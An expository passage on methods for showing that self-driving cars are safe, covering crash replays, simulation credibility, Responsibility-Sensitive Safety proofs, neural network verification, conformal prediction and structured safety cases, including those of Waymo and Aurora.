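Zhao and colleagues show that whether targeted scenarios find more faults than random driving depends on where the faults are. Suppose a tester divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, and the car has one fault, which affects only one of those scenarios.

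| | Affected scenario is rare | Affected scenario is common |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 0.01% | 20% |
| Chance of failure when it comes up | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that 10,000 randomly drawn tests find the fault | 10% | 63% |
| Chance that 100 tests in each scenario find it | over 99.9% | 5% |

In the second case, the fault does ten times as much harm on the road, but the scenario tests nearly always miss it because 99 percent of them cover other situations. A tester who combines both approaches would probably catch both faults.

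### Replaying fatal crashes

Old crash records are another source of scenarios, with the advantage that the danger was real. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the work was for Waymo, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and data recorders. After the researchers excluded vehicles too unlike Waymo's and roads outside its ODD, 72 crashes remained.

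The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software in 91 simulations. In 52, the software replaced the initiator, the driver who had made the first unexpected move. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react. A Waymo would usually have approached at a different speed from the original driver, and so might have missed the crash just by arriving earlier or later. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted its starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The other driver took no evasive action, which generally makes the test harder.

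The software avoided every crash in the initiator's role and 32 of the 39 in the responder's role. It made four of the remaining seven less severe and did not change the other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) adds that the software avoided or mitigated the crash in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it sounds. Waymo designs its software to obey speed limits and stop at red lights, so it will not start a crash by speeding or running a light. More importantly, the police files contain only crashes that human drivers had, so they omit any that only a robotaxi would cause, perhaps by stopping suddenly for a plastic bag. Scanlon and colleagues ran one simulation per case, apart from some variations in traffic-light timing, and they warn against treating the results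 as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

Waymo's later road record allows a rough comparison with the simulations. In both of its fatal crashes up to June 2026, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, as in the crashes that the simulated car could not avoid or soften. But the simulated car crashed in only 7 of the 91 simulations, or 8 percent, whereas Waymo's two fatal crashes on the road are about a third of the number expected of human drivers. Two crashes are too few to show that the simulations were optimistic, however, and the simulations covered only the first two parties in each crash, while one of the real crashes was a pile-up.

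### The attentive driver

Doing better than the original drivers is a low bar, because police reported that many of them were impaired. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger. They call the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and acknowledge that no human drives like this all the time.

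The model's response time depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds, and the researchers fitted that response time to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. After the delay, the model brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in just under 0.3 seconds, and it may also swerve. It starts from the position and speed that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers only the last moments before impact, and the model benefits from Waymo's cautious driving beforehand.

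Only 16 of the simulations involved a conflict that required urgent action, excluding those in which the Waymo was hit from behind. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for the model. A difference of two crashes could easily be luck. The model's performance may be the stronger finding, because it suggests that constant attention and a careful approach would have prevented most of these crashes, whether a person or software was driving.

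Waymo also uses the model to decide whether its software is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* explains that the company makes this 2022 acceptance criterion stricter or looser by choosing the model's response time. For example, at 15 metres per second with an obstacle 32 metres ahead, a model that responds after 1 second stops just in time, while one that responds after 1.5 seconds hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second, or 22 miles an hour. Software that hit the obstacle at 5 metres per second would therefore fail if the model's response time were set to 1 second, but pass if it were set to 1.5 seconds.

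*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a similar model to define which collisions count as preventable under a proposed United Nations rule against them. The paper leaves to future work whether the model drives as a skilled and attentive person would.

### Where the simulated world is wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the tester's deliberate changes to how often events occur, but not for errors in the tester's estimates of their real frequencies. If the tester in the earlier example assumes that the car ahead brakes violently in one encounter in 10,000, but it really does so in one in 5,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't correct this mistake.

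The rarest manoeuvres are the hardest to simulate accurately. The recordings that Feng and colleagues used in 2021 contained about 14,000 lane changes. By the rule of three, a kind of lane change that appears in none of them could make up as many as one in 4,700 lane changes. If a manoeuvre is missing from the recordings, the simulator treats it as impossible, so its score is zero and no challenger ever tries it. The researchers found that the speeds and gaps between vehicles in their simulated traffic closely matched the recordings. But those are everyday quantities, and they can match even if the simulator is badly wrong about the behaviour that precedes a crash.

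Simulations leave out some dangers. The 2021 study had no pedestrians and did not test perception, and the 2023 study left out weather. Safety standards also have a category for hazardous situations that nobody has yet identified, and a simulator can include these only by accident.

Simulated sensors are another source of error. Waymo's simulator reproduces the real sensors' range, field of view, noise and delays. For the 2022 comparison, the researchers set the delay of each software module near the slow end of its range. It is harder to know whether simulated camera images would make the car's software fail in the same cases as real ones, such as when low sun shines on a wet road.

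Other road users are harder still to simulate, because they react to the car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes modelling their behaviour over long periods as "challenging". When a safety driver takes over from the software, Waymo simulates what would have happened had the driver not intervened, but it models other people's evasive reactions only over a short time. In the Michigan simulator, each vehicle chooses its manoeuvre independently of what the others are choosing at that moment.

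According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), neither simulation nor actual driving alone provides enough information to decide confidently to release the software, and Waymo uses closed-course tests to check assumptions in its simulator.

The newest simulators use neural networks trained on recorded driving to generate camera images, lidar returns and the behaviour of other road users. This can make simulated scenes look much more realistic, and it may let testers add snow or a stray animal without building each scene by hand. But a learned simulator, like a learned driver, lacks a complete specification, because nobody can write down what every realistic scene looks like. If engineers train the simulator and the driver on the same recordings, both may be wrong about the same rare events. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each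 scene in ordinary traffic, which a network that generates convincing video may not provide.

### Checking a simulator against the road

Some regulators require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, but Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that rigorous methods for measuring credibility and translating it into risk were still lacking. They propose that a simulator should pass if, at a stated confidence, the failure rate it estimates is within a chosen tolerance of the rate estimated from real driving.

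They illustrate this with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 percent. The probability that the two underlying rates are within two percentage points of each other is 83 percent, so the simulator fails a 95 percent requirement. After engineers improve it, the simulated rate rises to 2.9 percent and the simulator passes. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios give a rate of 2.83 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2.69 to 2.98.

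That narrow interval applies only to the rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 5 percent, and the extra simulations do not narrow that range. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a worse problem with very rare failures, because a small road sample will usually contain none. A simulator that also produces none would then pass the comparison, even if it could never produce the failure. They conclude that the comparison has to be combined with other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

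Comparing a simulator's results with a fleet's real record is most useful for events the fleet has already had many times. Waymo has had 183 injury crashes, enough to estimate its overall injury rate with a standard error of about 7 percent. The company could therefore check fairly closely whether its simulator reproduces that rate, allowing for changes in software and cities. It has had only two fatal crashes, too few to check the simulator's death rate in the same way.

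## The case that only proof gives a guarantee

Road miles, prior knowledge and simulation all produce estimates of how often a car fails, and an estimate cannot rule out a failure that the sample missed. Some engineers therefore want to deduce safety from a mathematical model, the way builders calculate how much weight a bridge can carry. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. On this view, only a deduction can guarantee that a car is safe, though testing still provides evidence.

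### A rule for following distance

The best-known attempt to do this for driving comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one death per billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate they cite. They estimate that demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles of driving, and say that any change to the planning code would mean starting again.

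They don't think simulation solves the problem. Even if a simulator reproduces the crash rate of one version of the driving software almost perfectly, the next version might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that reaction, because the earlier version never caused it.

Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules based on the legal duty of care. The rules cover following, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. The simplest concerns a car following another in a single lane. Let *v*ᵣ be the speed of the rear car and *v*_f that of the front car. The rear car must keep a gap of at least

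*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time, *b* is the least it will brake afterwards, and *B* is the hardest the front car will brake. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

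Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. As an illustration, suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (34 miles an hour), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. Then

*d* = 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.3 − 14.1 ≈ 15 metres.

The proof that this gap is enough works by induction over time. While the gap is larger than *d*, the cars cannot be touching. When it shrinks to *d*, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* for *ρ* seconds, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case of this manoeuvre, so the cars do not collide during it. Afterwards the rear car is either at a safe distance or standing still, and the same argument applies again. With several cars nearby, each one sets a limit on the rear car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit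 satisfies them all.

The full paper extends the rules to junctions, pedestrians and roads without lanes. It proves that if all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions. For a single car among ordinary drivers, it claims only that the car's decisions will never make it responsible for a crash, as RSS defines responsibility.

This depends on the front car never braking harder than *B*. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car can obey the rule and still hit it at about 13 miles an hour. Setting *B* very high makes the assumption safer but requires a longer gap. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the example would have to be 29 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it.

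The proof also establishes only that the car will not be to blame for a crash; it does not rule out harm. RSS lets a car assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, and that nobody hidden behind a parked car will step out in front of it. If someone steps into the road too late for the car to stop, the car can hit them without breaking a rule. Keeping a safe distance does not stop other people from hitting the car from behind, as happened in both of Waymo's fatal crashes up to June 2026.

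### Testing the sensors separately

RSS assumes that the car knows where everything is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose checking this statistically rather than proving it, by testing perception in a way that needs far less data than testing the whole car.

Their design has three sensing channels, built separately and using different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority wins. A channel can miss a real danger or report a false one, and the system makes a mistake only if at least two channels make the same kind of mistake together. Suppose each channel makes each kind with probability at most *p* per hour, and any two make it together at most *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. Two kinds of mistake and three pairs of channels give

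P(mistake) ≤ 6*cp*².

If the channels are independent, *c* is 1, and a target of one mistake in a billion hours requires *p* to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in 77,000 hours. By the rule of three, each channel needs about 230,000 hours of recorded driving without a mistake, compared with three billion hours for the system as a whole. Engineers can also replay the recordings to test a new version of the software. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same calculation for two channels, multiplying 10,000 hours between failures for one by 10,000 for the other to get 100 million for the pair.

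The argument then depends on *c*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in it, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) tested the independence assumption on small image-recognition tasks. Even networks with different designs and separate training data made many of the same errors, with a correlation of about 0.6. If two such networks are each wrong on 1 percent of images, both are wrong on about 60 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. Training the networks to err differently could reduce the correlation to zero, but made each one less accurate.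 To imitate different sensors, the study also gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits. This helped more than separate training, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data that independence would allow.

These were toy problems, and a real camera and radar differ much more than two views of a digit. But real sensors can also share causes of failure other than weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the apparent position of objects while each sensor still seems to work normally.

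As with redundant software, joint failures are too rare to determine *c* by testing. Two independent channels that just meet the requirement would make the same kind of mistake in the same hour about once in three billion hours. The saving in testing therefore depends on engineering judgement about why sensors fail.

### Proving properties of a neural network

Another approach is to prove a property of the learned network itself. A verifier takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and tries to prove that *f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. It returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit. A common property is local robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

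There are far too many inputs for a verifier to try them all, but it can calculate the range of values that each neuron could take and pass these ranges through the network. Suppose a network computes max(0, *x*) twice and subtracts one result from the other, so that its output is always zero. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, each result also lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that tracks only the ranges can conclude only that the output is between −1 and 1, which is not enough to prove that it stays below 0.6. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 and checking each half narrows the output range to between −0.5 and 0.5, which is enough. Larger networks may need an enormous number of splits, so modern verifiers also track how the neurons' values depend on one another.

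The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, bearing, heading and speed, and the unmanned aircraft's own speed. One property is that the network never outputs "no conflict" if another aircraft is close, almost straight ahead and approaching head-on. Engineers can state this property exactly because each input is a physical quantity, but they have no exact way to state that an image contains a pedestrian.

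An annual competition measures the tools' progress. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 problems ranged from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The number of parameters can overstate progress, because proving that a change to one pixel is harmless is much easier than proving that slight changes to all of them are. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

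Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier rules allowed for this with a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computer.

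For driving, the larger difficulty is that a proof of local robustness covers only small changes to one image. Even with a million such proofs, the next street scene would almost certainly differ from every one of those images by more than the proofs cover.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can also use a simplex architecture, which leaves the learned planner unverified and adds a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A runtime monitor lets the planner drive as long as the backup could still bring the car to safety, and otherwise switches to the backup.

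Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 16.1 metres to stop. The monitor checks the plan every tenth of a second, and the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the planner may continue, because 18.5 metres will remain after the next step. At 17 metres, the next step would leave only 15.5, so the backup has to brake now. The engineers don't need to know how the planner works, because the monitor only has to check one step at a time.

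Production cars already use related designs. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 computes separate safety constraints from individual sensor channels. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a fallback trajectory.

*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a fallback layer behind a learned planner in simulation. The layer cut collisions by 95 percent and close calls by 40 percent, but the car drove too passively about 30 percent more often. The remaining collisions show that adding a fallback does not by itself guarantee safety. In one failure, the car was driving near the dividing line and an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, which together exposed a flaw in the implementation.

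A cautious backup can also leave the car stuck. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reports tests in which a system that used RSS as its check could not keep the car moving whenever an object stayed in front of it. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may pass its monitor's checks and still be a hazard to the drivers behind.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee about a learned model without examining how the model works. It puts a margin around each prediction, wide enough to contain the true answer in a chosen share of cases.

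Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers measure its errors on 999 recorded cases not used for training and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th is 1.2 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around each new prediction. The new case must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 cases are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th (ignoring ties), so the chance that the circle contains the pedestrian is 950/1,000, or 95 percent. This holds however poor the network is, though the circle will be large if the network is poor. In general, for *n* recorded cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the radius is the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

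Exchangeability is a form of the assumption that the test sample represents future use. It fails if the recordings come from a dry summer and the car then drives through a wet winter. It can also fail because the car uses the circle to choose its path, and pedestrians react to that path.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 95 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose 98 percent of pedestrians walk steadily and the circle contains them 96 percent of the time, while the other 2 percent run and the circle contains them only 46 percent of the time. Average coverage is still 95 percent, but the prediction fails for more than half of the runners, who are the people most likely to need it. Engineers can calibrate separately for runners, but only if they can recognise runners and have recorded enough of them. They cannot do this for kinds of pedestrian they have not thought of.

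The method also needs large samples. A miss rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 recorded cases, because with fewer cases the formula requires an error larger than any on record. A miss rate of one in a billion therefore requires about a billion cases.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a driving system. Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result can be either a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

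They use a self-driving car to explain why testing falls short. Even if it drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate could rise later, for example if people begin to drive more aggressively around automated cars.

Under the proposal, engineers could write the specification in formal logic and use a neural network to classify objects as pedestrians. This makes it possible to write the specification without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but the proof is then only as good as the network's classifications.

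In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only shifts the problem, because its supporters still have to convince people that the world model matches reality and that the verifier is sound. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term, and that engineers have understood the practical obstacles for decades.

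Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will be imperfect, but argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs makes its assumptions explicit. They also suggest including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

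This condition is demanding for a car. Suppose a step lasts a tenth of a second and the model is wrong once in a million steps. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the guarantee holds for an hour with a probability of only about 96.5 percent. Many model errors would be harmless, but the proof cannot rely on this. To keep the chance of an error below one in a billion per hour, ε, the chance of an error at each step, would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and no argument from within the model can show that it is that small.

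Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on that limit holds whatever the exact temperature is. RSS similarly assumes a maximum braking rate for the front car without predicting when its driver will brake.

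This works well when the limit is narrow enough to be useful. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but a pedestrian on the kerb could step out at any moment. A model that allowed for everything pedestrians can physically do would slow city traffic to a crawl. Ammann herself considers the approach less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, as in much of city driving. She sees better prospects for it in managing electrical grids and supply chains.

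She also proposes a runtime monitor that switches to a backup when observations depart from the world model. A commenter on Ammann's post, who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is fair criticism of the word "guaranteed" as most people would understand it. But when a guarantee depends on assumptions, a monitor is useful for detecting when one of them has failed. It still has to do so in time, and it may be using the same sensors that caused the problem.

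### What is left to test

Even people who prove theorems about RSS go on to test it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to check that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. It then converts the model into code and runs it in simulation to look for cases where the simulated cars behave differently from those in the proof.

Proof therefore lets engineers test assumptions instead of crash rates in much of their work, and some assumptions are far easier to test. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake in a few thousand trials on a track, without waiting for fatal crashes. If a verified check enforces the following distance, a company can also replace its planner without driving billions of miles again, because the proof holds for any planner subject to that check. This avoids one of the strongest objections to counting miles, which is that every software update restarts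 the count.

No proof shows, however, that the car will detect a pedestrian. The evidence for this still comes from samples, so a company that retrains its perception network has to test it again. Recordings make those tests cheaper, but they contain only the pedestrians that the recording cars encountered.

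## The case for a structured safety argument

A company about to remove the safety driver may have a proof about following distance, error rates for its perception network, millions of simulated encounters and a short road record. None of these alone shows that the car is safe, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to write out how the evidence fits together and what assumptions that relies on, so that others can look for weak points.

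The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*). It spread in Britain after a government committee concluded in the 1970s that prescribing specific precautions had not made workplaces safe. The committee found that firms followed rules without thinking and that many rules were out of date almost as soon as they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their own precautions.

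A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Phoenix". Its authors divide this into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. At every step they explain why the sub-claims, if true, would establish the claim above, and state their assumptions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step in the reasoning.

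### Yielding at a crossing

One branch of a case might be "the car yields to pedestrians at crossings". Nobody could test that wording, so the authors first make it precise. In its ODD, at up to 15 metres per second (34 miles an hour), the car fails to yield to a pedestrian with right of way at a marked crossing in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. The figures here are invented, but the sub-claims and evidence might look like this:

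1. *The requirement is correct.* Lawyers and engineers have turned the traffic law of each state into conditions that software can be tested against, such as whether someone waiting on the kerb already has priority. The evidence is a record of their review.
2. *The car detects the pedestrian in time.* With a delay of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 42 metres to stop. In 60,000 recorded encounters with a clear view, the network registered every pedestrian from at least that far away.
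3. *The car yields to the pedestrians it detects.* It did so in all of 60,000 simulated encounters, which testers drew to match how often each kind occurs on real streets.
4. *The brakes work.* Engineers have measured them on a track and analysed how their parts can fail.

By the rule of three, the second and third sub-claims each have an upper bound of one failure in 20,000 encounters. The car can fail to yield only by detecting someone late, choosing wrongly or braking badly. If brake failures are rare enough to ignore, the total failure rate is at most the sum of the two bounds, or one in 10,000, even if the two kinds of failure are not independent. But each bound has 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that both are right could be as low as 90 percent. Restoring it to 95 percent would take about 74,000 encounters of each type without a failure.

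The argument holds only if the recorded crossings represent future ones, simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, and the company runs the same software it tested. A reviewer could also raise several defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument.

A parked van might hide a pedestrian until the car is 8 metres away. The 60,000 recordings are irrelevant to that case, so the safety argument needs a fifth sub-claim, that the car slows down when something blocks its view of a crossing. To stop within 8 metres by braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car must already have slowed to about 19 miles an hour.

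The people who labelled the recordings might have overlooked the same dim figures as the network, in which case the test would have counted no misses. The company could check for this by asking a second team to label a random sample using lidar as well as video.

The recordings might include only 600 encounters with wheelchair users. Even if the network missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate for that group is one in 200, which is 100 times weaker than the bound for pedestrians in general. The company has to either collect more recordings or leave the doubt open and tell whoever approves the release.

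A car that stopped at every crossing, whether or not anyone was there, would also pass all of these tests. A limit on false alarms would exclude it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a draft of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, required developers to support claims about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

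### Four standards

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions, such as a camera cable working loose. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine one of four integrity levels, A to D. At level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate such rates from data on individual parts. For software, the standard specifies development and testing methods instead of a failure rate. The standard does not cover a car whose parts all work as designed but whose network fails to recognise a pedestrian.

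ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of that kind. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. They choose the criterion themselves and decide how much searching is enough.

Engineers can estimate how often a new type of hazard will turn up, even though they can't list the unknown types. Suppose they sort 10,000 hazardous encounters into types, and 20 of the types have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next hazardous encounter will be of a new type at 20/10,000, or one in 500. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the encounters into types, and it doesn't measure how dangerous a new type will be.

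UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. The latest edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added trucks. The standard lists topics that a case must address and includes many prompts to make its writers less likely to forget a hazard. But an extract on GlobalSpec describes its requirements as necessary and "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. The standard also leaves the hardest question, what counts as safe, to the developer. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case.

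ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers learned components. Developers who follow it derive requirements for a network from those for the whole vehicle, justify their choice of training and test data, and argue that the remaining errors are tolerable. For the crossing, they would have to explain why 60,000 recordings are enough and why so few include a wheelchair. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full ISO standard, and it leaves developers to choose the accuracy thresholds.

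Companies need to use several of these standards together. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) judges ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for levels 3 to 5, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a broader document on automated driving, to fill the gap. None of the four specifies how many crashes are acceptable.

### What Waymo and Aurora have published

The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides this goal into three layers. The architectural layer covers the vehicle and its equipment, the behavioural layer covers how it drives, and the operational layer covers its operation, including maintenance and remote assistance. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria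 that Waymo applies before each release, each of which forms a branch of the case.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards, their causes and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what result |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
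| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, in tests and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
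| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring in service, with the power to suspend it |

The crossing would come under at least three of these: collision avoidance, rules of the road and vulnerable road users.

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up the risks from such different sources in a fully quantitative way, although UL 4600 strongly recommends summing them. Waymo's managers therefore weigh the results by judgement. The specialist responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can block a release and has done so.

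The board also decides how a release goes into service. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or divide the miles unevenly between cities. Suppose the evidence supports only an upper bound on the crash rate of one serious crash per five million miles. A cap of 500,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.1 while the company gathered more evidence.

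According to Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025), no autonomous vehicle company had previously shared so much detail about its safety processes. The paper gives no targets or pass marks for its criteria, so an outsider can judge whether they are sensible, but not how demanding they are or how close a release came to failing. The results are easier to check after release, because Waymo's crashes appear in federal reports.

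Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the structure of its safety case. The first public version showed the top four levels of claims. The framework covers the whole company and the vehicle's whole life, from design to scrapping. Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* says evidence can include informal internal audits of whether staff follow procedures. Aurora calls its release step "closing" the case. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* reports that the company considered this step critical to starting driverless freight between Dallas and Houston, and Aurora's *Guiding the industry* says it has since closed cases for several releases. Outsiders can check the published claims for missing topics, but they cannot check whether a claim is true without the evidence behind it.

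### Checking the assumptions in service

A safety case written before release contains predictions, and some of them will be wrong. UL 4600 requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions in the case still hold.

In the crossing example, the safety case assumes that the network detects a pedestrian late at most once in 20,000 encounters, or five times in 100,000. The company could count late detections in service. If it counted 12 in the first 100,000 encounters, the assumption would almost certainly be false, because a true rate of five per 100,000 would produce 12 or more only about 0.5 percent of the time. The company would know this even if every car had stopped in time, and it could slow the cars near crossings before anyone was hurt.

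An indicator is useful only if someone has worked out what a bad reading would mean for the argument. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) observes that UL 4600 and related publications offer many indicators but often don't spell out how they contribute to safety. It proposes linking each indicator to the claim it supports, and adding "meta-indicators" to check that the indicators themselves work. The count of late detections needs such a check, because the car's log will not include a pedestrian the car never detected. Staff could review random recordings to estimate how many pedestrians the log leaves out.

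### How a safety case can fail

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, describes the aircraft's recently completed safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The original manufacturers wrote it without involving the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base, few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel lay close to hot pipes.

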